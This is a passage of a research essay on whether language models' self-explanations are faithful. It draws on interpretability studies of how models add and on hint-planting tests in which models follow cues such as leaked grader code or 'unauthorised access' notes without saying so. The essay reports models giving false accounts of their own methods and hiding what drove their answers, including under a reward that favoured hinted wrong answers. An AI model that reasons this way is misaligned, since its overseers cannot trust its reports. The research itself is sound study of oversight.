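Catchers who described their gaze wrongly had reasoned that the ball goes up and comes down and that their eyes follow it. Plausible theories are even more available to a language model, because it learned to write explanations from text written by people. That text contains many descriptions of adding two numbers by carrying the one, and almost none of how a Transformer adds them. When someone asks a model how it did a sum, the most likely continuation is the schoolbook method, whatever its layers computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the schoolbook method, although it adds in a different way.

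This part of the analogy looks strong. An explanation that comes from human text will be true whenever the model's method matches the human one, just as the catchers' theory was true of balls that fell short. Many correct explanations are therefore only weak evidence that a model can observe its own processing. The informative cases are tasks where the model's method differs from the textbook method.

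*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly compares models to the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, but cautions that the mechanisms differ. It adds that human introspection may combine information from several sources, so that a person's report is neither a direct reading of the decision nor pure invention. A model's explanation might likewise follow a textbook outline but include some accurate details of how it did the task.

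### One network, perhaps several mechanisms

One objection to the analogy is that people may use different brain systems to move and to talk. Reed and colleagues cite patients who can make precise movements guided by sight but cannot report what they see. They also cite evidence that frontal areas plan an action while parietal areas, further back, control it from moment to moment. If that separation is why catchers cannot describe catching, the analogy is weaker, because a language model uses the same layers and weights to produce its answers and its explanations.

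Queloz and Beckmann give reasons to think that using the same network to answer and explain does not ensure that the explanation matches how the model got the answer. A network can contain many mechanisms that work side by side without coordination, and the ones that produce an explanation may have little to do with the ones that produced the answer. In a test they describe, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft" where the scheme required a rhyme, and when asked, correctly answered that the two words do not rhyme. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports the same kind of gap for procedures such as comparing decimals, and attributes it to separate pathways for explaining a procedure and executing it.

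In these cases the model explains the task correctly but performs it incorrectly, the reverse of catching. They still show that a model's ability to explain a task can differ from its ability to do it. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because Queloz and Beckmann accept that behaviour alone cannot show whether the circuitry for rhyming was missing, unused, misapplied or overridden.

Using the same network to do a task and to explain it may also help. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that when models were trained to explain their own behaviour, their explanations kept up with changes in that behaviour, even though the explanations used in training stayed the same. Sharing a network seems to make it possible for a model to access its own processes, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

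Queloz and Beckmann think that in people, explaining and doing usually go together, and that someone who explains a task normally follows the principles they cite. This describes addition fairly well, since most people learn it from instructions they can later repeat, but it is a poor description of catching a ball, which nobody learns that way. A model's training data includes instructions for addition too, but training rewards the model only for producing the right next token, by whatever method works. A model may therefore learn even addition more the way people learn to catch than the way they learn addition at school.

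### Written reasoning and open activations

A chain of thought can be part of a model's computation, unlike a catcher's report, which comes after the catch and plays no part in it. It is more like the working someone writes out during long multiplication, which is informative because part of the calculation happens on paper. The catching experiments therefore apply mainly to explanations a model gives afterward, and to what it computes in the pass that produces each token.

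Written working can still mislead. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It wrongly calculates the third side as 16, then adds the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. A reader who followed the written steps would get 33 instead of 30. The 13 must have come from a computation that the model did not write down.

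Models also differ from catchers in that researchers can inspect and change their activations. Reed and colleagues could only infer what controls a catch, but Lindsey and colleagues could intervene directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain and high blood pressure and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, and its activations included a pattern that represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can disturb vision. When the researchers suppressed the pattern, the model's leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This access makes a model's explanations much easier to check, though it doesn't make them any truer.

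### Three requirements for a test on models

Given these differences, the analogy can suggest a hypothesis about models but cannot settle whether any particular model describes itself correctly. The hypothesis is that when a model's method differs from the one people usually describe, its after-the-fact explanation will follow the usual description, with no less confidence. The analogy also suggests how to test this. Two of the three requirements below adapt the criteria that Shanks and St. John (1994) set for research on people in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, and the third comes from how Reed and colleagues used confidence ratings.

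An investigator must first show that the information in question affects the model's behaviour. In one experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using data in which certain actors' names tended to go with one verdict. Swapping a name for one associated with the opposite verdict often flipped the model's answer. An explanation of those answers that mentioned only the reviewer's opinions would have left out the effect of the actor's name.

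Such tests need controls, because changing one thing often changes another. If the housing officer deletes the greeting from a repair request, the message also becomes shorter, so a fair test would replace the greeting with other words of the same length. If switching off a component leaves the answer unchanged, the model may still have been using that component beforehand. When researchers switched off one of the components that GPT-2 uses to copy a name, backup components in later layers took over.

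The investigator must also give the model a fair chance to report the information. As in the catching experiments, the investigator can ask an open question first, then name the relevant factor, and finally offer a list of options, while keeping the original question, the answer and any written reasoning in the conversation. A model that leaves out the greeting when asked an open question may mention it when asked whether the greeting mattered. Chuma and colleagues distinguish tacit knowledge that the right question can bring out from knowledge that is lost when made explicit, and an investigator cannot tell these apart by asking one vague question.

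A model may agree with whatever a helpful question suggests, so the investigator should also ask about some factors that had no effect. If the model accepts those as readily as the greeting, its "yes" to the greeting means little. Even a model that picks the true factor might have worked it out from the input, as an outsider could, so a correct report does not by itself establish privileged access.

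Finally, the investigator should check whether confidence is lower when the report is wrong. The catchers' confidence was not, and Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that people could not draw on the information controlling the catch to doubt their answers. The investigator can ask a model to rate its confidence, or request the same explanation many times and see how often it changes. The rating has to be about the explanation, because a model can be rightly certain of a sum and wrong about how it did it.

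If a model is less confident in its false explanations than in its true ones, some information about its processing may be reaching its reports, and a reader could use the confidence ratings to decide which explanations to check. Equal confidence would fit the idea that true and false explanations both come from human text, but it could also mean that training has made the model sound equally confident about everything. Lower confidence can also mislead if the false explanations happen to concern harder problems, so the comparison should use tasks that the model performs equally well.

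## Establish how the model does the task: the case of addition

To show that a model has described the wrong method, researchers first have to find the method it used, as psychologists did for catching. Addition is a convenient task for this because most people know the school method, its intermediate results are definite, and several research groups have looked for those results inside models.

### Two paths to 95

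Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and traced its answer, 95, back through the network. They describe their findings in terms of features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to appear with one kind of content, such as numbers ending in 9. Two groups of features contributed to the answer in parallel.

One group estimates the size of the sum. It includes a feature for adding something near 57 and another for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and these lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other group deals only with last digits. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes sums that end in 5. Neither path produces the answer alone, but any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to somewhere between 88 and 97, the last digit settles it. (A fuller diagram in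 the companion paper, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, adds a third path of medium precision.)

The feature for 6 and 9 resembles one cell of the addition table that children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues explain why a network needs features like this. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers contributes to that total separately. Suppose one feature responded to every pair that makes 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for those two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions go into both. So if the first two pairs pass the threshold, at least one of the others must pass it too, and the feature would also respond to a pair that makes 4 or 6. The network therefore can't get from the two numbers to their sum in one step, and features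 for particular pairs provide the step in between.

The researchers then changed the model's activations to check that it relied on these paths. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although by the same logic the answer should have been 92. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Suppressing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

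The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In one text, it was active where the model had to supply the publication year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

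Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in a conversation, requesting a one-word answer. It answered 95, and they asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The model replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. The researchers traced how the model produced this 95 and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the carrying method it described.

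The first step of that explanation is partly right. The model does combine 6 and 9 using something like a memorised table, but the feature supplies only the final digit, 5, not 15. The rest doesn't match the circuit the researchers traced, in which they found no 1 carried from the ones to the tens and no component that adds 3, 5 and 1. The model doesn't need a separate carry because its estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

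### How researchers trace a circuit, and what they miss

A circuit is a set of components in a network that do a task together. Circuits are hard to trace because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate part of each layer of the model. The second network uses features, only a few of which are active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on a typical token.

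For a given prompt, the researchers substitute these features for the parts of the model that the features imitate. They hold fixed the model's attention, which determines which earlier tokens it draws information from, and add a correction for what the features fail to reproduce, so that the final output is identical to the original model's. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one. The resulting diagram is huge, so they prune it to the parts with the most influence on the answer. With the usual settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the diagram explains. A person then labels the remaining features, mostly by looking at texts in which they are active, and groups similar ones.

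The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, because the second network could imitate that model using different steps. To test the hypothesis, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

This method can miss several things. Because it holds attention fixed, it can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, for the end of the Second World War, the diagram showed only that information came from option B's position, not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The corrections also stand for activity that nobody has interpreted, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku the features leave a reconstruction error of about 22%. By default the diagram leaves out inactive features, even when suppressing one of them decided the answer. Lindsey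 and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

The evidence that the model uses the two paths for addition is good, since changing them changed its answers in roughly the expected way. The evidence that it does nothing else is weaker. Failing to find a carry doesn't rule one out, because it could be in the part of the model's activity that the features don't capture.

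### Remainders on circles

Researchers have used different terms to describe how other models add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines positions the way one adds hours on a clock face. In May 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a study of Llama 3.1 8B, the open model that uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The full paper is *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), and Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* is a plainer account.

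Llama represents a number by its position on several circles at once. Each circle records the remainder after division by a particular number, called its period. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 all share one position. To add two numbers, the model adds their remainders on every circle in parallel. For 36 + 59, the calculation is:

| Period of the circle | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Total | Remainder of the total |
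|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 | 16 | 19 | 35 | 15 |
| 50 | 36 | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 |

Adding remainders on a circle means adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The two angles add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5.

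The last row of the table already gives the answer without the other circles. Goodfire treats the purpose of the small circles as an open question, but suspects that they help to tell a number from its neighbours. Neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, but only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, and the model's positions are not that exact. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that handle odd and even, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring numbers.

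This looks much like what Claude 3.5 Haiku does. The large circles give the approximate size of the sum, and the small ones give its last digit. There is also no carry. On the circle with period 10, the total of 15 wraps round to 5, and no other circle receives the 1.

To test the account, Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of layer 18, and accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead switched off all the other neurons there, accuracy fell only to 86%. Most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers had probably missed some neurons that work with the larger circles.

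They also copied the relevant part of the layer 18 activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to answer 14, which is 6 plus 8, since August is the eighth month. Across month questions, the model gave the predicted total in over 60% of cases, counting answers such as 114 instead of 14. It never answered with a month. The total was often right even when the model had answered the original month question incorrectly, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

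The most direct test of the circles also has the clearest weakness. The researchers moved the model's position on the circles to that of another number, and its answer changed to match, but they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal. The experiment therefore shows that the circles can control the answer, but not how much they control it at their usual strength. Goodfire describes the story as "compelling, but incomplete". Feucht and colleagues add that they studied only one model and did not work out how it converts the total into a month.

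A follow-up by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, gives more evidence that the circles are only part of how the model gets these answers. They asked the same model month questions with totals of up to 96, and it got 36.3% right. They then trained it only to make its circles more regular, without telling it whether its answers were correct, and accuracy rose to 73.3%. Copying the improved positions on the circles back into the original model raised its accuracy to only 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the activations had changed the most reproduced most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something else that matters.

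### Looking for the carry

A third description of addition is closer to the school method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B and other models. In their example, the model is adding 347 + 231 = 578, and the researchers replace the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answers 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended combination of digits in 51% of sums for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

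If a model added column by column, the school explanation would be partly right. But the sums in these tests were chosen so that no column exceeded 9, so they never required carrying, which is what distinguishes the school method from adding each column separately.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry itself. Dalton used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers have released checkpoints (saved versions) from successive stages of its later training. The early checkpoint had learned from example answers. The middle one had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and the final one had also learned from rewards for answers that a program could check. The problems were sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

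Dalton first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's activations. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, probes predicted whether a column receives a carry with 71% accuracy for the early checkpoint and 74% for the final one. Always guessing the more common case would have scored 57%. The best average was 75%, for the carry out of a column, where guessing would have scored 55%. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, the probes did little or no better than guessing. So the activations contain information about carries, but not very clearly, and training after the early checkpoint seems to have made little difference.

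Dalton then tried to change the carry. Suppose the model is adding 2,314 + 5,243 = 7,557. In 2,319 + 5,248, the units column also ends in 7 but carries a 1 to the tens, so the answer is 7,567. If the model has an internal carry, replacing its carry during the first sum with the carry from the second should produce 7,567, with only the tens digit changed. Dalton counted a swap as a success only if the model gave exactly the predicted answer.

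The first of the two swapping methods learns from 1,024 pairs of sums which part of the activations to exchange. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) with the early checkpoint and eight (12.5%) with the final one. The part it exchanged took up about half the dimensions of the activations. The second method copied over all the activations in one layer for the eight tokens before the column calculation, and it didn't produce the predicted answer for any of 64 pairs. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probes had found had no more effect than pushing them in random directions.

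The model's written reasoning had a much clearer effect. Dalton took the reasoning that each checkpoint had written for 77 problems and gave it to all three checkpoints to finish. Every checkpoint got more answers right with the final checkpoint's reasoning than with reasoning from either earlier checkpoint. Since they all benefited, the advantage seems to come from the text and not from how the final checkpoint reads it.

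However, that comparison only covers reasoning from different checkpoints, not answering without reasoning. On 100 shorter sums, the early checkpoint got 99% right without written reasoning, 96% with the final checkpoint's reasoning, and 89% with its own. Written reasoning did help the final checkpoint on the broader set of problems. Among the problems it finished both with and without reasoning, its accuracy rose from 86.9% without reasoning to 93.1% with it. It often failed to finish longer problems.

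Mistakes in the written reasoning also affected the models' answers. Dalton found ten sums that the early and final checkpoints could both do unaided, but that the early checkpoint had got wrong when it wrote out its reasoning. Given that reasoning, the early checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums, and the final checkpoint did so on seven.

### Information that is present and information that is used

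Finding the carry with a probe is weak support for a model's claim to have carried the one, because a probe does some of the computation itself. Whether a column produces a carry depends on its digits. If the activations only indicate that both digits are large, the probe can learn to predict a carry that the model never computed. The film of the catchers' gaze was weak evidence of their method for a similar reason.

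Llama also contains information that it apparently doesn't use in the sum. Besides its circles for numbers, it has one on which the twelve months lie in order, and a probe can find it at the word for the month. But Feucht and colleagues could not find the circle of months at the point where the model combines the month with the six to answer "six months after August". There the model adds 8 and 6 in the ordinary way. Someone who knew only that the circle exists would probably guess that the model goes halfway round it.

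To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change it and see the answer change accordingly. But a failed intervention doesn't show that the information is unused. Dalton's swaps may have failed because Olmo has no separate carry, because it spreads the carry over more tokens or layers than the swaps covered, or because it represents the carry in a form that these methods can't isolate. Similarly, Todd and colleagues found that copying the circles on their own had hardly any effect, although other experiments suggest that the model uses them.

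So nobody has shown whether Olmo carries internally. If it claimed to have carried the one, its claim would be unconfirmed. There is more reason to doubt Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim, because researchers have found another method that accounts for its answer.

### Two replies on the model's behalf

"How did you get that?" can mean "How did you work it out?" or "How is it done?" A teacher who asks a pupil this often wants to hear a correct method, and a pupil who recites one has done nothing wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have taken the question in the second sense, in which case it gave a good answer to a different question from the one intended.

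This is a fair objection to Lindsey and colleagues' conclusion that the exchange shows a model with an ability but no insight into it. They report asking the model only one open question, which is much less help than Reed and colleagues gave the catchers. They did not tell the model that they already knew the school method, or offer it several descriptions to choose from. The exchange shows that the model's explanation was false, but not that the model could not have given a true one.

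The explanation is equally misleading to someone who has to rely on it, whether the model misunderstood the question or lacked access to how it did the addition. The model wrote in the first person and the past tense, so a reader would naturally take the explanation as a report of what had happened.

The second reply is that a model may really carry when it writes out the columns. To add 36 and 59, it might write that 6 and 9 make 15, that it puts down 5 and carries 1, and that 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The pass that produces the 9 can then use the 1 already in the text, so "I carried the 1" would describe a step that took place there. The model would still need some internal method, such as its table of last digits, to get from 6 and 9 to 15. It can't have carried this way in the conversation about 36 + 59, where it had to answer in one word.

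Dalton has some evidence that this happens. In 51 four-digit sums, Dalton stopped the model from attending to particular parts of its reasoning while it wrote the rest. Hiding only the statement that applied a carry disrupted the answer about as much as hiding a random statement. Hiding both that statement and the earlier one that worked out the carry disrupted the final checkpoint clearly more than hiding a random pair. Presumably the model can recover the carry from one statement if it can't read the other. But hiding the pair also disturbed other digits and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the effect can't be due to the carry alone.

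The same explanation about carrying can therefore be accurate for one answer and not the next, depending on what the model wrote before it answered. Writing out steps doesn't guarantee that they match the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues found that the written reasoning matched for a square root but not for a cosine.

### What to match when several mechanisms run at once

Even someone who knew the whole circuit would have to decide how much of it an explanation should cover. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied. Queloz and Beckmann compare a model to a jury with a new panel every day. Each panel reads the notes left by the others and adds its own. The jurors vary in quality and nobody presides, but the jury has to deliver one verdict. A model's explanation of its own answer usually gives one line of reasoning, even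 when several mechanisms produced the answer.

How much it matters that an explanation leaves out a mechanism depends on how the mechanisms combine. When the model adds, one mechanism estimates the sum and another computes its last digit, so an explanation of the answer 95 must mention the first to account for the 9 and the second to account for the 5.

In other tasks, parallel routes can duplicate each other. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas, which lead to Austin, but it also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. An explanation that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin would leave out the direct connection. The omission seems harmless here, because the route through the state was strong enough to decide the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the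 model answered Sacramento. If two routes were equally strong, removing only one might not change the answer.

Mechanisms can also compete. Lindsey and colleagues studied one attempt to trick the model into giving harmful instructions, and found some circuits that promoted compliance and others that promoted refusal. An explanation that named only the circuits that prevailed could be accurate about that answer and still give a false sense of security, since a slightly different prompt might change the outcome.

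A reasonable standard is that an explanation should include the mechanisms that would change the answer if altered, alone or together, and describe roughly how they combine. An engineer would want more detail, but most readers would not. The standard doesn't require settling whether features or circles better describe addition, and Ameisen and colleagues regard the two descriptions as largely compatible. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have met the standard without mentioning neurons, by writing that it estimated the total, worked out the last digit separately and put the two together.

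## Plant a known influence and see whether the explanation mentions it

In the research on addition, researchers had to work out the model's method before they could judge its explanation. Checking whether an explanation leaves out an influence can be much easier, because researchers can supply the influence themselves. Nisbett and Wilson did this with the word pair "ocean–moon". They knew the pair made students more likely to name Tide, so they could tell that the students' reasons were incomplete. Researchers do the same with language models by planting a hint (a cue to a particular answer) in the prompt.

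### The procedure

Miles Turpin and three colleagues introduced this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed a model several solved multiple-choice questions, with the options reordered so that the right answer was always (A), and then asked a new question. Models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Turpin's summary, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reports that such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. Some of the arguments relied on an ambiguity in the question. Others were sound until near the end, where a mistake or caveat led to the wrong answer.

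Most later experiments follow the same four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted one.
4. Judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledges that it used the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of the cases kept in step 3 that pass step 4. Step 3 matters because an explanation isn't misleading if it leaves out a hint that had no effect. To pass step 4, an explanation usually has to do more than mention the hint. A model might work out an answer independently and then remark that the hint agrees with it, which doesn't disclose an influence. Researchers normally have another language model make these judgements because they need thousands of them.

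### Six kinds of hint

The best-known results come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* in April 2025. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two reasoning models, meaning models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The hints were of six kinds:

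| Kind of hint | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A user or a Stanford professor suggests an answer |
| Consistency | An earlier turn in which the model appears to have given that answer |
| Visual marker | A black square next to the right option in solved examples, and next to the hinted option in the new question |
| Metadata | Tags around the question that include an answer |
| Grader code | A piece of marking software that accepts only one answer |
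| Unauthorised access | A statement that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer |

Some hints were right and others were wrong. Both models switched to the hinted option more often than to the other options, so the hints affected their answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations disclosed the hint 25% of the time and R1's did so 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19% for R1.

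Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. In one example, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long case for fish and never mentions the hint. The models also tended to disclose hints less often on harder questions.

Chen and colleagues had to allow for answers that would have changed anyway. Any addition to a prompt can tip a close decision, and if the answer lands on the hinted option by chance, there is no influence to disclose. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, give the corrected score as

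score = (share of kept cases that disclose the hint) / α, up to a maximum of 1

Here α is the estimated share of the kept cases in which the hint caused the change. The estimate comes from how often the answer moves to options that the hint did not point to. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, and q the share on which it moves to some other new option. There are n − 2 of those other options. If chance changes are spread evenly, each option receives q / (n − 2) of them, including the hinted one. So

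α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) p)

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions, first without a hint and then with one. With the hint, 20 answers change to the hinted option and 8 change to one of the other two. Chance therefore accounts for about 4 changes per option, and probably for about 4 of the 20 changes to the hinted option, so α is 1 − 0.08 / (2 × 0.20), or 0.8. If the model discloses the hint in its reasoning in 5 of the 20 cases, the raw rate is 25% and the corrected score is 0.25 / 0.8, or about 31%.

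Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of reinforcement learning by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems and rewarding it for right answers. They expected harder problems to make the model rely more on its written reasoning and therefore disclose more. Disclosure at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. It then levelled off at rates of 28% and 20%, and further training did not raise it.

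Another experiment rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the training set-ups it disclosed the hint less than 2% of the time. Neither experiment rewarded disclosure.

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. A model that needs its chain of thought to reach an answer may be less able to leave out what influenced that answer. The low rates are therefore weaker evidence about tasks that a model can do only by writing out the steps.

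### Newer models and wrong hints

Anthropic later stopped relying on this test. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4 reported that the model used such clues much less than earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings. The assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated that Anthropic no longer had a workable test of this kind.

A replication in late 2026 found that this was too strong. It tested ten Claude models, ten GPT models, four Gemini models and six open-weight models, and all thirty still followed hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the models in the 2025 experiment, but much more often than Anthropic's assessments implied. Leaked grader code was by far the most effective wrong hint for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a user's suggestion had almost no effect. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more than most other models and rarely disclosed them. A human researcher designed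 the experiments and an AI agent ran them. The researcher was about 85% confident that the basic conclusions were right.

All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones. The median difference was about 34 percentage points, but part of it came from how the test works. An experimenter can use a right hint only on a question that the model first got wrong, because otherwise the hint could not change the answer. Some models had only a dozen or so such questions in one of the two question sets. A model may also find the right answer on a second try without relying on the hint. When asked again without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected itself about 15% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%.

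The correction for chance doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that chance changes are spread evenly over the options. Here they tend to go to the right answer, which is also the hinted one, so the test counts many cases where the model corrected itself independently as undisclosed use of the hint. As a control, the replication asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the ones the model got right at least once, about 41%. The median difference fell to 19 points, but all thirty models still showed a difference.

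*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that statements in a chain of thought usually serve a purpose, and that a model may leave out a hint because mentioning it brings no benefit. This could explain the remaining difference. When a hint is right, the model can often find a sound argument for the answer and doesn't need to cite the hint, but good arguments for a wrong answer are scarce, so the hint may be the best support available. If so, a model is more likely to mention a hint when it is misleading, which is also when a reader most needs to know about it.

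*CRoS* (2026) avoids the problems with correct hints by using only incorrect ones, on questions the model first answered correctly. The questions are also open-ended, so a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

Many of the newer scores are also not comparable with those of older models. For Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, and for all the GPT and Gemini models, the replication had only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned. GPT-5.6's low disclosure, for example, could be partly due to the summaries.

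### The verdict depends on the judge

In the replication, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had found in 2025, and nobody has explained why. It also appeared to disclose hints far more often, though the choice of judge may explain part of that difference. Claude Opus 4.8, the main judge, marked hints as disclosed much more often than the older Claude 3 Opus did on the same transcripts. The older judge's figure was close to the 2025 one. Nobody can tell which judge was more accurate without an independent record of which reasoning depended on the hint.

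In one disputed transcript, R1 answered a question about whether a buyer could rely on an earlier spoken agreement about a price. R1 wrote that the metadata gave the answer as B and that it should "align with that", but it also worked through the law and reached B. Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on the hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway. Both readings are reasonable, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

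In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) had already found that R1 disclosed the hint 74.8% of the time, almost double its 2025 score. Young tested twelve open-weight models on 498 questions with wrong hints of the same six kinds. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether it disclosed the hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Besides the judge, Young points to possible updates to R1 and more explicit hints as reasons its score may have risen. The unauthorised-access hint, for instance, told the model to use the information.

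Young also scored the same cases by searching for keywords and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Overall disclosure was 82.6% by this method and 69.7% according to Claude Sonnet 4. For the hint that cites a professor, the figures were 97.3% and 53.9%. Among the five kinds of hint that both methods could score, this one had the highest disclosure rate by the keyword method and the second lowest according to Claude Sonnet 4. This is probably because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer relied on it. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge, and even a ranking within one experiment can depend on the judge.

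Where the model mentions the hint also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer, using 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used none of them in its 819 final answers. The percentages are rough because the word lists included common terms such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". But the difference between reasoning and answers is large, and someone who reads only the answer will miss most disclosures.

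### Telling the model to report hints

One possible remedy is to ask models to disclose hints. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) compared three sets of instructions on eleven models, again with wrong hints. When asked only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of responses. Telling them that researchers were monitoring their reasoning had no clear effect (21.8%). When told to check for hints and state what they found, they mentioned the hint in every response. In a follow-up with seven kinds of hint, the rate under this last instruction was between 85% and 90%. These percentages include responses in which the hint did not affect the answer, so they are not disclosure rates as Chen and colleagues define them.

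Mehta then gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint. In 150 of 220 responses (68.2%), the models appeared to report a hint anyway. The exact figure is doubtful because Mehta's software counted a response as a report if it contained words such as "hint", "notice" or "observe", so "I notice no hints" could count. The same flaw could have inflated the 100% figure, because a model told to look for hints is likely to use those words whether or not it finds any.

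The instruction also seemed to make the answers worse. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed the wrong hints in 53.2% of cases, up from 29.5%. Mehta suggests that looking for a hint makes it more prominent. But Mehta did not use matched questions for the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and under the plain instructions they said they had in 99.4% of responses. Mehta concludes that the models had deliberately left the hints out, but this doesn't follow. The hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it when asked, whether or not it had affected the first answer. The confirmation shows only that the model can identify the hint in the text, as an outside reader could.

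### Influences nobody planted

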